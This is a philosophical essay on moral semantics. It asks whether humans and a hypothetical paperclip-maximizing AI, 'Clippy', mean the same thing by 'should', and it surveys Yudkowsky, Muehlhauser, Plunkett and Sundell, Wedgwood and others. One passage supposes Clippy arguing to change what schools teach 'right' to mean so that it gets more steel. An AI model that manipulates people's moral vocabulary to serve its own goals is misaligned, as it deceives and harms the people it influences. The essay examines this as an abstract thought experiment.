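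A reader commented on the essay, in a comment that begins *Is this a fair summary?*, that we should care about morality because "morality" refers to what we care about, and "we care about what we care about". This would make the account trivial, but Yudkowsky's example of the pill shows that he didn't quite believe it. The summary is more accurate for people who have not taken the pill, because what they care about fixes what their word "morality" refers to.

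The argument about justification is therefore not much evidence that our standard is good, because most standards, including Clippy's, would pass the same test. A few would fail, such as a rule to do whatever one's grandfather said, if he said never to live by another person's rules. Passing at least shows that a standard doesn't undermine itself in this way.

Yudkowsky had defended this sort of circle in *The Meaning of Right* by comparing it with reasoning about reason. To find out which of our habits of thought to distrust, we have to use our own brains. If we ask why the universe looks simple, we may conclude that it is simple, and this explanation appeals to us partly because it is itself simple. He saw no way to avoid this circularity, since no argument could make a rock start reasoning.

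Hallquist's post quotes Yudkowsky's description of minds that expect things to happen less often the more they have happened before. If we ask why they keep using a method that never seems to work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They justify their method by using it, and we do the same with ours. Few people would conclude from this that we have no reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. If these minds' ability to justify their method by its own standards is no objection to our way of predicting sunrises, it is hard to see why Clippy's ability to justify its values by its own standards should be an objection to our morality.

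The comparison with reason is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every circle of this kind discredits a standard, but it doesn't give our standard any advantage over Clippy's. The backward predictors want to know when it will get light and keep getting it wrong, whereas Clippy wants paperclips and gets them. A commenter on Hallquist's post thought that any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind would eventually accept modern physics, but that a paperclip maximizer could be just as sane and intelligent without coming to value life or justice.

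The two standards still differ somewhat, because our values can conflict and a person can use one to criticize another. Yudkowsky gave the example of our ancestors' belief that they should enslave defeated enemies, which sympathy and ideas of fairness could count against. We could therefore have come to reject any particular value, as we eventually did with slavery. Clippy has only one final goal, so it has nothing else to criticize that goal with.

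Most of us would count this in our favor, but we would be judging by our own standard. Clippy would regard it as a weakness, since an agent that might argue itself out of making paperclips would probably make fewer of them. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have found a neutral standard. He thought that anyone who worries that doing right isn't "really" better must mean some standard by "really", and that this standard would probably rank life above paperclips too. A moral realist could accept that "really better" has a meaning but deny that any human standard, however extended, captures it.

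### Whether Clippy is mistaken about morality

The realist may also say that Clippy is wrong about what is right. In the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, someone compared Clippy to a creationist who knows what scientists believe and doesn't care. The reply was that the creationist has a false belief about the origin of the Earth. The critic then asked how this differs from Clippy mistakenly believing that morality consists of making paperclips.

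A defender of Yudkowsky's view agreed that this would be a mistake, but said that Clippy could also fail to care about morality without being mistaken about it, because two agents can have different goals without disagreeing about any fact. The critic answered that this was what the defender had to prove. The defender replied that the point showed only that the view was consistent, and that anyone who inferred a mistake from a difference in goals ought to give a reason.

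Both of them had a point. A man with a headache who walks past a pharmacy may know it's a pharmacy and not want any medicine, or he may think it's a bank. He could have walked past without making a mistake, but that doesn't show that he made none. Similarly, matching figures for the steel don't show that Clippy has no false belief about what is right. But the critic can't infer a false belief from Clippy's goal without assuming that anyone who knows what is right will want to do it.

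One commenter tried to support the defender with Aumann's agreement theorem. Roughly, it shows that two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities can't keep disagreeing once each knows what the other now believes and both know that they know this. There is no similar theorem for goals. Another commenter pointed out that the theorem assumes the same starting probabilities, and asked why we should expect rational agents to share those but not their goals. The question is fair, because agents who can start with any probabilities can also keep disagreeing in their beliefs, yet when two of them disagree about the age of the Earth, we still think at least one is wrong.

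The critic also asked whether we would be happy to define truth as "the earth is 5 billion years old, etc." A creationist could do the same with a different list and say that scientists care about something other than truth. The defender can reply that a creationist who acts on his beliefs will make wrong predictions about things like how bacteria come to resist antibiotics, while Clippy can predict everything that will happen to the steel. This difference is important, but it shows that Clippy has made no moral mistake only if moral mistakes would make its predictions wrong, and most realists don't think they would.

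*By Which It May Be Judged* lists three possible causes of a dispute about fairness. Someone may have misjudged what their own standard requires. For example, if there is only enough pie to keep one of three people alive, someone might conclude that they should still divide it equally, when their own idea of fairness requires drawing lots. Someone may have a fact wrong, such as how many pies there are. Or the people may be using the word for different standards, in which case they just want different things. Yudkowsky put Clippy in the last group. The realist would add a fourth possibility, that someone's whole standard is mistaken. The list leaves this possibility out, so it can't be used to argue against the realist.

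Yudkowsky left it out because he thought that moral facts are logical facts. His reason was that we can't make it right to kill babies by changing anything in the physical world, not even by rewriting a stone tablet of morality. But this doesn't show that moral facts are logical. On Putnam's view, we also can't describe a possible world where water is something other than H2O, yet chemists discovered what water is. The tablet example shows only that what is right doesn't depend on what anyone has written down.

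In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai objected that moral thinking doesn't resemble logic. If a system of logic is consistent and we have checked a proof, we can stop worrying that someone will prove the opposite. We have no such method in morality, where people often find that one argument reverses the conclusion of another. Dai accepted that we could use logic to study how a person thinks about morality, but pointed out that we could also use it to study literary critics. He worried that calling morality logical would lead people to expect it to be more certain and stable than it is.

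Dai and Yudkowsky would still disagree, though perhaps less, if they stopped using the words "morality" and "logical". One reader had suggested that their disagreement might then disappear. Yudkowsky could accept that we have no method of proof, since a distant digit of pi has a definite value even if nobody calculates it. But his account requires that reflection be coherent, so it has a problem, whatever words he uses, if moral arguments can go on reversing each other forever.

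The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) discussed both essays in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. He thought Yudkowsky was largely right, including about the pie, but had "simply sneaked in the assumption" that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. According to Pigliucci, neither logic nor physics justifies that assumption. Logic needs axioms, and in ethics they come from biology, in particular from the needs and goals of conscious social animals like us.

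Pigliucci misquoted the sentence he was criticizing. Yudkowsky had used a "greater than" sign marked *B* to show that the standard for "better" ranks life above paperclips, and Pigliucci's version has "and" instead of the sign. The sign makes it clear that the ranking comes from our own standard, so Yudkowsky was hardly hiding it. But Pigliucci was right that Yudkowsky gave no reason for the ranking that someone without that standard would have to accept.

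It isn't clear that biology gives a non-circular justification either. A reader named Ian suggested that, for Yudkowsky, human biology explains why we care about morality and not about paperclips. Pigliucci thought this was inconsistent with Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgment is logic "all the way down", but the two claims are consistent. A calculator's history can explain why it adds, but it doesn't make the sums correct. And if facts about human nature could justify our goals, facts about how Clippy works could presumably justify making paperclips.

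Another reader mentioned that people's moral judgments can change with the smell of the room. Pigliucci replied, "They do, but they ought not to." Most of us would agree, but sensitivity to smells is also part of human biology. Pigliucci therefore needs a way to decide which parts of our nature to reason from, much as Yudkowsky needs a way to keep the judge's toothache out of her criterion.

Pigliucci criticized Dai more strongly. He pointed out that logic also covers arguments that make a conclusion probable without proving it, and that disputes over the evidence for evolution and vaccines don't make us doubt the facts. He placed ethics between mathematics and literary criticism, but closer to mathematics. His reply answers Dai's claim that logic requires proof, but it is a weaker answer to the point about reversals, because biologists can usually say what evidence would settle a dispute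 about vaccines, while people who disagree about punishment often can't say what would settle theirs.

None of this shows that Clippy is mistaken. Pigliucci's axioms come from the nature of humans and relevantly similar beings, a group that presumably excludes Clippy. Dai didn't argue that Clippy had overlooked a moral fact.

### An argument at breakfast

Leah and Tom look after their mother, who has dementia. Most mornings she asks where her husband is. He died four years ago. Leah thinks they should tell her that he died, and Tom thinks they should say that he has gone to work.

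If Leah says that lying to their mother is wrong because they shouldn't do it, she has given Tom no new reason. If Tom says that "right" means whatever he would decide after thinking it over, and that he has thought it over for a month, Leah can't tell him what he has missed. It's also hard to say what he was trying to find out during that month.

Suppose instead that Tom describes what happens when Leah tells the truth. Their mother cries as if hearing the news for the first time, and by lunchtime she has forgotten it and asks again. Leah hadn't seen this, because she leaves for work at eight. She reminds Tom that when their grandmother was ill, their mother made them both promise never to humor her like that. Tom had forgotten the promise, and he isn't comfortable breaking it just because she can no longer hold them to it.

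Both are now using some of their moral convictions to question others. Leah's concern for her mother makes her doubt her rule about lying, and Tom's respect for promises makes him doubt that he should always spare her pain. Neither could justify these convictions to someone who had no moral convictions. That doesn't undermine their argument, because either of them can still lose.

Tom could have ended it much earlier by saying that he and Leah wanted different things. That might be true, but he had no good reason to think so before he heard about the promise. They eventually agree that if their mother asks whether her husband is dead, they will say yes. When she only asks where he is, they will ask her to tell them about him.

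## Whether people who mean different things can still disagree (2011–2026)

Leah and Tom argued about lying without defining "wrong". In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a LessWrong post of June 2011, Luke Muehlhauser recommended asking for the definition first. His example was the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. Once people have said which they mean, they can answer the question without deciding which definition is correct.

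Muehlhauser applied this to moral words in invented dialogues. In one, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the Northern European welfare state is better. The other speaker, the Austere Metaethicist, asks what he means by "better". Harris means whatever tends to maximize the well-being of conscious creatures, and the Austere Metaethicist tells him the evidence favors the welfare state. In another dialogue, the theologian William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities. By "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". The Austere Metaethicist replies that gods don't exist, so the definition doesn't connect to anything real. The same objection would apply to defining "sound" as fairies carrying messages through the air.

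The Austere Metaethicist could help both the human and Clippy, who each want the steel. If the human means "saves the most lives" by "should", the steel should go into ambulances. If Clippy means "yields the most paperclips" by "clippy-should", the steel clippy-should go to the wire mill. Both claims are correct, and they don't contradict each other.

Calling human morality objective doesn't give it an advantage over Clippy's standard. Muehlhauser distinguished three things people might mean by an objective moral fact: that it doesn't depend on minds at all, on the opinions of any sentient being, or on human opinions. Harris's morality is objective only in the second and third senses, because well-being is a fact about minds. Craig's is objective only in the third, because God is a sentient being with opinions. Muehlhauser pointed out that a morality based on a chimpanzee's preferences would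 also be objective in the third sense. Clippy's standard is objective in all three senses, because the number of pieces of bent wire in the world doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels.

Muehlhauser also thought that Moore's open question was out of place once a speaker had stated a definition. On this view, if Harris has defined "better" for the purposes of the conversation, he has already answered anyone who asks whether well-being is really better. But Moore had allowed that people can give words new senses. His question was about the sense "good" already had, and Harris's definition doesn't answer it.

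### What the definitions leave out

People readily accept that "sound" sometimes means vibrations and sometimes an experience, but they are less willing to accept that "right" varies in meaning this way. A LessWrong commenter imagined an egoist who says a murder is right and explains that by "right" he means "serving my interests". Someone who thinks morality consists of God's commands would not answer, "Well, that's true."

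The commenter compared moral disputes to an old dispute about fire. Some chemists thought burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and others thought burning things combine with oxygen. Both groups were talking about the same thing and disagreed about its nature. A chemist who announced that by "fire" he meant the release of phlogiston would have made the dispute harder to settle. Muehlhauser asked how people could share a concept of morality if they disagreed about its most fundamental properties.

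With fire, part of the answer is that both chemists could point to the same burning log. The egoist and the believer may also share examples, if both learned "wrong" from parents who scolded them for hitting other children. The human and Clippy share no such examples. Clippy would agree that humans call hitting children wrong, but it didn't learn clippy-should by being told not to hit anyone.

Another example from the same discussion doesn't depend on a shared concept. A deontologist and a consequentialist sit on the board of an institute that plans to build an artificial intelligence. Each says "We should build one that follows my theory". Suppose the Austere Metaethicist translates each statement into its speaker's own terms. The deontologist is then saying that building a deontological machine follows certain rules, and the consequentialist that building a consequentialist one would have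 the best results. Both statements may be true, but the board can build only one machine. Calling the rest of the argument a dispute over definitions hides the two members' disagreement about what matters.

One definition on Muehlhauser's list does mention what motivates people. He credited it to Will Sawin, who had discussed the example of Bob and "water". On this definition, "you ought to do it" stands for whatever statement would motivate someone to do it if they believed the statement. For the human, the statement might be that ambulances would save lives. For Clippy, it would be that the wire mill would make more paperclips. This explains why the two words have the same practical role, but the statements are about different things, and both can be true.

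Muehlhauser didn't think asking for definitions was enough. In his post, a woman named Alex asks how to do what is right and admits she isn't sure what she means by "right". The Austere Metaethicist says she hasn't asked a coherent question. An Empathic Metaethicist offers to help her work out what she means by studying the mental processes that led her to ask. Muehlhauser suspected that people's definitions of "ought" never match what they intend by it, because they can't discover what they intend through introspection. He agreed with Yudkowsky that our values are too complicated for simple definitions.

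Muehlhauser thought moral words, unlike the word "sound", deserved this effort because they concern what we want. He thought people would probably not like the result if they remade the world according to their current best guess about what they want.

Empathic metaethics might show that the two board members share a standard and that one of them has misapplied it, or it might show that they don't share one. Applying it to Clippy would not take long, since Clippy already knows that it wants paperclips. We can use Muehlhauser's method to find out whether two people mean different things, but that leaves open whether they can disagree if they do.

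### Arguing over a word by using it

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people who mean different things can still disagree. Hare had inferred from the disagreement between the missionary and the cannibals that both sides meant the same by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reply that this inference confuses what people disagree about with what their sentences literally express.

They begin with a case outside ethics. One person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another says, "No, there are two". According to a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", and we take it to mean "exactly one" because a speaker who knew of more would normally have said so. On that theory, both sentences are literally true. The two people still disagree, since the first believes there is exactly one proton and has conveyed this.

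These two mean the same thing by their words, but in another example, Oscar and Callie don't. They have just tasted the chili they are cooking, and they agree about how hot it tastes. Oscar says that it's spicy, and Callie says that it's not spicy at all. A dish counts as spicy if it is hotter than some level, but nothing has settled what that level is in their kitchen. If Oscar is using a low level and Callie a high one, both statements are true.

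Oscar and Callie have good reason to argue anyway, because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice. Oscar thinks they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie thinks they shouldn't. These views conflict, even though neither has mentioned the word's meaning. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers use a word to argue over what it ought to mean.

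People can also negotiate over how to use words that have no adjustable level. Plunkett and Sundell borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. Suppose one caller always counts animals as athletes and the other never does. We could give them two words, "athlete" for people and "athlete-or-horse" for both, but neither caller would be satisfied, because people admire athletes and the callers are arguing over whether a horse should get that admiration.

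One side of a negotiation over how to use a word can be mistaken. A chef who tells a biology class that tomatoes aren't fruit may be speaking truly in the sense he uses at work, but the botanist's sense is better for the class because it groups together things that belong together in nature. The outcome can matter much more, for example to a prisoner when the word is "torture". The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain on the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two officials who follow these definitions might both speak truly when one says that waterboarding is torture and the other says that it isn't. Plunkett and Sundell think that the second official also conveys that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic.

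Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that their view draws partly on Stevenson's persuasive definitions. Unlike him, they don't assume that moral words have a special emotive meaning.

### The missionary again

Suppose the missionary's "good" refers to being gentle and the islanders' "good" refers to collecting many scalps. The missionary says a certain shy fisherman is good, and an islander says he isn't. Both statements are true. But suppose the islanders choose as chief whoever they call good, and tell their children to copy him. If the missionary's use of the word caught on, the fisherman would become chief. The missionary and the islander then have at least as much to argue about as Oscar and Callie.

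Hare's inference therefore fails, since the disagreement would exist even if the two sides meant different things. They may still mean the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that we can't settle the question by pointing to the disagreement.

The missionary might protest that he is arguing about killing, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell would answer that the topic of an argument can differ from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to decide which car to buy. The missionary may argue over the use of "good" because he wants the killing to stop. They add that ordinary speakers can't be expected to notice such fine distinctions, so his protest would not refute their view.

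But suppose the islanders get tired of arguing and let the missionary decide what "good" means. They invent a new word, "blick", and from then on the chief is whoever is most blick. The missionary has won the negotiation over the word "good", but almost all of the missionary's objections remain.

Plunkett and Sundell answer this in their discussion of Moral Twin Earth. The two peoples there seem to disagree even if they have never met and so have no shared word to negotiate over. Plunkett and Sundell argue that each people already has a view about which concept should guide how its members live and what they hold each other responsible for. When the two peoples meet, they can express these views by arguing over "morally right". On this account, the missionary could object to "blick" because it guides the islanders' choices. This better explains what he cares about, but it makes the word itself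 much less important.

### Whether Clippy has a stake in "right"

Clippy doesn't use "right" to decide anything, but it would have a strong interest in the word's meaning because humans are more likely to do what they call right. If schools taught children that "right" meant "increasing the number of paperclips", Clippy would probably get more steel. It might therefore argue persistently for that meaning, while the human would want schools to keep teaching the old one, so the two would have a real negotiation over an English word.

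However, Clippy would just as happily change the meaning of "patriotic" or "fashionable" if that got it more steel. It would want us to use "right" for making paperclips, but it wouldn't think we had ever misunderstood rightness.

It is also unclear whether the two sides disagree about how to use "right". The human thinks that people *should* use it in the old way, perhaps because this helps them treat each other well. Clippy thinks that people *clippy-should* use it in the new way, because this leads to more paperclips. If "should" and "clippy-should" refer to different properties, both claims may be true. We explained the apparent conflict over the steel as a conflict over how to use a word, but we need the two words we started with to state that conflict.

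Plunkett and Sundell discuss a difficulty with what they call basic normative terms, which we can't explain using other normative terms. An argument over "torture" can be about how we should use "torture". But if people argue over "should" in the same way, they are asking how we should use "should", and it's not clear that we can describe their dispute without assuming that they mean the same thing by "should". Plunkett and Sundell grant that this might rescue Hare's argument, if his missionary and cannibals are using the most basic word for "good" and not a word for moral goodness in particular. They reply that philosophers have used the argument for many words that aren't basic, and that nobody has established which words are.

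That reply is a reasonable defense of their main claim, but it doesn't help with Clippy, because if any word is basic for Clippy, it is clippy-should.

Plunkett and Sundell's account of disagreement shows at most that the human and Clippy disagree in attitude, which was never in doubt. They hold that when two people disagree, they accept things that no single person could rationally accept together. These can be plans or desires as well as beliefs. The human wants the steel used for the ambulances and Clippy wants it made into paperclips, and nobody could rationally plan to use all of it for both. But Plunkett and Sundell present this condition only as necessary for disagreement, and they mention people in different possible worlds who might meet it without disagreeing. At times, though, they reason as if meeting it were enough.

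Oscar and Callie presumably both want their guests to enjoy the chili, so one of them could be wrong about which use of "spicy" would lead to a better dinner. If the guests leave their bowls half full and ask for water, Callie has learned something about how they should have used the word. The human and Clippy share only small purposes, such as keeping the steel dry until they have decided.

### A shared part of meaning

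Plunkett and Sundell explain the disagreement by what speakers convey beyond the literal content of their words. Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, explains it by the meaning of the words themselves. He argues that "right" can refer to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth while the two words share part of their meaning, and that this shared part allows the two peoples to disagree substantively.

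He points out that Putnam thought the meaning of "water" included more than its reference. Putnam also included the facts that the word is a mass noun, that it stands for a natural kind and a liquid, and that people think of water as colorless and tasteless. "Water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth share all of these features. So two moral words could differ in reference without being as unrelated as "bank" for money and "bank" for a river.

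But sharing part of a meaning can't be enough for disagreement. The two words for "water" share a lot, but the travelers in Putnam's story have nothing to disagree about once they know the chemistry. Geirsson therefore needs to say which shared part makes disagreement possible for moral words. If it is that the words guide choices, "should" and clippy-should share it too, and the human and Clippy can disagree just as the two peoples do. If it is that the words are used to reason about well-being, Clippy's word lacks it, and the human and Clippy can't disagree in this way.

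Geirsson also doubts that the two thought experiments are similar enough for our judgments about "water" to support Horgan and Timmons. Putnam assumed that the two words for "water" refer to different liquids, whereas Horgan and Timmons use their story to decide whether the two words for "right" differ in reference. Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson listed other differences in 1999. For example, there is no XYZ on Earth, but both moral properties in the Moral Twin Earth story probably exist on both planets. People on Earth keep some promises when breaking them would do more good, and Twin Earthlings sometimes do what has the best results. According to Geirsson, Rubin argued that these differences do not significantly complicate our judgment about Moral Twin Earth. This seems right as far as it goes. If we found XYZ in a lake in Scotland, we would still not call it water.

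### Sonya and Kano

Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat* (2024), go further and deny that disagreement depends at all on people meaning the same thing. They distinguish a disagreement, which is a conflict between people's beliefs, from a dispute, which is a conversation in which people try to express that disagreement. Someone who disagrees with a lecture may ask a question so muddled that nothing in it contradicts the speaker, but they still disagree.

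Their characters, Sonya and Kano, come from the video game *Mortal Kombat*. Kano is from another world, where people speak something close to English. In one example, he seems to say that it's fine to torture puppies for fun, and Sonya is horrified until she learns that his people use "torture" for what she calls playing, so the dispute is merely verbal. In another, he says that it's fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". Sonya has misunderstood him again, but she has no reason to feel relieved, because they still disagree about whether it's fine to torture conscious beings that can speak.

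People can also disagree when what they each say is true. Kano has told Sonya that their match will begin the next time it rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west, meaning that the clouds are moving away and the match won't begin soon. But there might be clouds in the west that neither has noticed. Then both statements would be true, although Kano and Sonya disagreed about the clouds in the east.

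Elliott and Isserow use these examples to defend analytic naturalism, the kind of view Jackson held, on which the meaning of a moral word depends on its place in a people's moral theory. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it isn't. Elliott and Isserow grant Horgan and Timmons that the two words for "obligatory" refer to different properties, and that both speakers have said something true. They then look at what else each of them believes:

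1. Sonya thinks that what is obligatory in her sense usually gives people especially weighty reasons that don't depend on self-interest.
2. Since she thinks that giving to charity is obligatory, she concludes that there are usually such reasons to give.
3. Kano thinks the same about what is obligatory in his sense, and he thinks these are the only such reasons.
4. Since he thinks that giving to charity is not obligatory, he concludes that there are usually no such reasons to give.

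The two conclusions conflict, and neither contains the word "obligatory". So Sonya and Kano disagree in belief, and we don't have to suppose they are negotiating over a word or merely want different things.

Horgan and Timmons could object that "reason" may also refer to different things in the two languages. Elliott and Isserow answer that the theories would still have to connect in similar ways with things like motives, feelings and behavior. If the theories make similar connections but apply "obligatory" to different acts, they will probably make conflicting claims about the rest of the world, and at most one can be entirely true.

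They contrast this with another imaginary people, who call an act "right" only if it raises the heart rate and say that regular "obligatory" acts build muscle. We would be tempted to conclude that these people are talking about exercise. Like theirs, Clippy's word tracks something we would not call moral. But unlike someone who merely talks about exercise, Clippy uses its word to decide everything it does.

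Applying their argument to the steel requires a claim about reasons that the human accepts and Clippy rejects. There may be no such claim if an agent's reasons depend on its goals, because both can accept that the human has most reason to build ambulances and that Clippy has most reason to make paperclips. The human might instead say that everyone has a reason to save the patients, whatever they want. Clippy can contradict this only if it uses "reason" for the same thing as the human does, and that is as uncertain as whether they use "should" for the same thing.

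Elliott and Isserow's answer about the rest of the world doesn't help either. The human and Clippy agree on everything they can state without "should" or clippy-should, so they can't have conflicting beliefs about motives, feelings or behavior.

Suppose Sonya and Kano learn every fact about charities, guilt and what people do for each other, and correct their theories. They may then agree about charity. But if they still give people opposite advice, Elliott and Isserow can't attribute this to a remaining mistake about non-moral facts. Sonya and Kano would be in the same position as Chappell's omniscient Bob and Sally, whose case Yudkowsky also found hardest to explain.

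Elliott and Isserow are more helpful on whether Clippy can understand us. Horgan and Timmons had objected that, if analytic naturalism is true, people with different moral theories can't grasp each other's moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that someone who knows how their own theory relates moral properties to each other and to the rest of the world can understand a theory that relates them differently. Otherwise, nobody could reject part of the morality they grew up with. Clippy could therefore learn what humans mean by "right" without caring about it, as Yudkowsky supposed.

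### What other people say

Elliott and Isserow say they asked some colleagues about the Kano who would torture anyone able to speak, and the colleagues agreed that the disagreement was more than verbal. Researchers have also asked people who aren't professional philosophers about moral disagreement.

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told participants about two judges who reached opposite verdicts on an act, such as stabbing a passerby to test a new knife. Participants rated how far they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. In some versions, both judges came from the participant's own culture. In others, one belonged to an isolated tribe of warriors or to an alien species, the Pentars, who have no interest in friendship, love or happiness and whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

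A Pentar is very close to a paperclip maximizer, except for the shape it wants to make. Participants were less inclined to say that somebody must be wrong the more the second judge's way of life differed from their own. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people are not firmly committed to objective moral truths, and that their answers depend on how different a perspective they are considering.

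In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics*, Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) asked people separately whether two speakers disagree and whether at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. They found moral conflicts in which people tended to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Elliott and Isserow quote Khoo and Knobe's conclusion that a theory has a problem if it *does* predict incompatible content in every moral disagreement. The finding is evidence against Hare's assumption, shared by Horgan and Timmons, that two people who really disagree about what is right can't both be speaking the truth.

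It's harder to say what the answers show about meaning, because participants could give the same rating for three different reasons. Someone who denies that at least one of the Pentar and the human must be wrong may think that moral truth is relative. Or they may think that the Pentar isn't talking about morality at all, which a firm moral realist could also think. Similarly, if a British diner says that burgers come with chips and an American says that they don't, neither need be wrong, because the British diner means french fries. A participant might also take "wrong" to mean "unreasonable", and think that a Pentar can't be blamed for thinking like a Pentar.

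The difference between the first two explanations is crucial to our question. Participants agree with Yudkowsky about Clippy if they think the Pentar's word refers to something else, but not if they think the Pentar means the same as we do and that the truth varies with the judge.

The wording of the story can also affect the answer. If the story says in English that a Pentar finds the stabbing "permissible", participants get the Pentar's word already translated. A better experiment would describe only how Pentars use the word: they say it before they act, they never do what it rules out, and they apply it to whatever adds pentagons. Researchers could ask participants how to translate the word, and only then whether the Pentar and the human disagree and whether one of them must be wrong.

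Even then, Dowell would doubt that people who understand "right" can tell when a foreign word means the same thing, and Plunkett and Sundell would not expect ordinary speakers to know whether a dispute is about a fact or about how to use a word. Participants can better report that two people seem to disagree. But they might say this of the Pentar and the human just because one wants the man with the knife stopped and the other is counting pentagons.

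## What could make both words refer to the same thing (2001–2026)

Asking people whether they disagree with a Pentar can't tell us what the Pentar's word refers to. To prove that "should" and clippy-should refer to the same thing, we would need a theory of what fixes the reference of such words, and a reason to think that Clippy's word meets the theory's conditions. Boyd's theory implies that the two words refer to different things, because different properties regulate their use. Jackson's theory doesn't support shared reference either, because we have no reason to expect Clippy to reach the same conclusions as us on reflection.

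Two other theories look more promising. According to one, if a word settles what its user does, it refers to what should be done, whatever the user applies it to. According to the other, some properties are so much easier to refer to than similar ones that people can refer to the same property even when they use a word quite differently.

### Wedgwood on practical role

Ralph Wedgwood's *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) argues that a moral word's role in practical reasoning determines both its meaning and which property, if any, it stands for. The idea is easiest to see with the word "and". Suppose explorers meet people who join sentences with the word "blip". These people accept "A blip B" whenever they accept both A and B, and they infer both A and B from "A blip B". If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, "A blip B" must be true when A and B are both true,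 and false otherwise. So "blip" means "and", and the explorers can work this out without knowing anything else these people believe.

Wedgwood treated "x is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than y" in a similar way. As Sinclair (2017) explains in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, the rule for this phrase is that someone who accepts that x is better commits themselves to doing x rather than y if they do either. So if it is rational for them to accept the claim, it is also rational for them to intend to do so.

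To get from the rule to a reference, Wedgwood assumed that intentions can be correct or mistaken, as beliefs can. The phrase then refers to the relation that meets two conditions:

1. Whenever x stands in this relation to y, it is correct to intend x rather than y, and a mistake to intend y rather than x.
2. Whenever it is correct to intend x rather than y, x stands in this relation to y.

Wedgwood concluded that the phrase refers to the relation of being a better thing to do. If clippy-should follows the same rule, it refers to the same relation, even though Clippy applies it to very different acts. Clippy would then be like one of the explorers' hosts who says "Snow is black blip grass is green", using a word that means the same as ours to say something false.

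The human and Clippy could both be right about the steel, because Wedgwood's relation holds between two acts, an agent and a time. The human's claim is about what is better for the human to do, and Clippy's is about what is better for Clippy to do. Similarly, penicillin can be good for one patient and dangerous for another who is allergic to it, and "good for" refers to the same relation in both cases. If the correct intention for an agent depends on the agent's own goals, the two words could refer to the same thing without either party being mistaken. As with Gibbard's plans, they contradict each other only when they are talking about what the same agent should do.

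### Whether an inner rule is enough

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, argued that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little", because someone can follow his rule perfectly without showing any sign of trying to keep track of a property.

Suppose that Ana flips a coin each morning to choose between two plans, calls the winner "flim", and always does whatever is flim. On a simple reading of Wedgwood's theory, "flim" refers to being the better thing to do, because Ana uses the word to settle what she does, and she is wrong about which plan is flim roughly half the time. It seems more natural to say that "flim" refers to whatever the coin picks, or to nothing.

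The "blip" example made the theory look stronger than it is, because "blip" came with rules for when to accept a sentence containing it as well as rules for what to infer from one. Wedgwood's rule covers only what follows from accepting that something is better. Sinclair points out that Christopher Peacocke, whose theory Wedgwood was extending, also allowed rules for applying a word in response to things outside the thinker's mind. If people apply a word when they see something green, and infer from the word that the thing is colored, we have good reason to think the word refers to green. If they made only that inference, the word could just as well refer to red.

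Wedgwood could reply that it isn't rational for Ana to accept that a plan is better because of a coin. This seems true, but the rule for "better" doesn't include a standard for when to accept such claims. Without a standard, Ana's word seems to qualify, but if we add the one that humans use, Clippy's word probably won't meet it.

Wedgwood's second condition is meant to narrow down the reference without such a standard, and it does so if there are already facts about which intentions are correct. But anyone who doubts that Clippy has made a mistake about the steel will also doubt that its intention to make paperclips is incorrect, so we need another argument to show that there are such facts.

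Sinclair thinks it implausible that a word refers to a property in the world if someone can be fully competent with the word without tending to be sensitive to any such property. He concludes that a theory based on inner roles supports Stevenson and Hare's view that moral judgments are partly motivational states. On that view, the human and Clippy would disagree because their attitudes are opposed.

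He also describes a much thinner notion of reference that someone with this view can accept. In this thin sense, "right" applies to the things that are right, and there is nothing more to say about how it does so. To apply this notion to Clippy's word, "clippy-should", we first have to decide whether to translate it as "should". If we do, it applies to what should be done, and Clippy is mistaken about the steel. If we leave it untranslated, it applies to what clippy-should be done, and Clippy isn't mistaken. The thin notion doesn't give us a reason to prefer either option.

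### Whether Clippy's word has the role

Clippy-should guides Clippy's choices by definition, but something can guide behavior without following Wedgwood's rule. A thermostat's reading of 15 degrees causes the boiler to come on, but it doesn't commit the thermostat to anything. If the boiler fails to start, nobody thinks the thermostat is irrational.

Clippy does more than a thermostat because it plans. But suppose it plans by estimating how many paperclips each act would yield and performing the act with the highest estimate. The thought that guides it is then simply "this yields the most paperclips", which leads to action only because Clippy wants paperclips, much as "this contains caffeine" leads a tired person to pick up a cup. If the person gave up caffeine, the phrase would still mean the same thing, but it would no longer lead them to pick up the cup.

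A different Clippy might make the same estimates and then also conclude, "So this is the thing to do". We could tell the two apart by rewiring each to want staples. If a Clippy keeps applying its word to acts that yield paperclips but stops performing them, the word described paperclip production all along. If it starts applying the word to acts that yield staples, the word expresses its conclusions about what to do. Only this second kind of word is a good candidate for the role that Wedgwood described.

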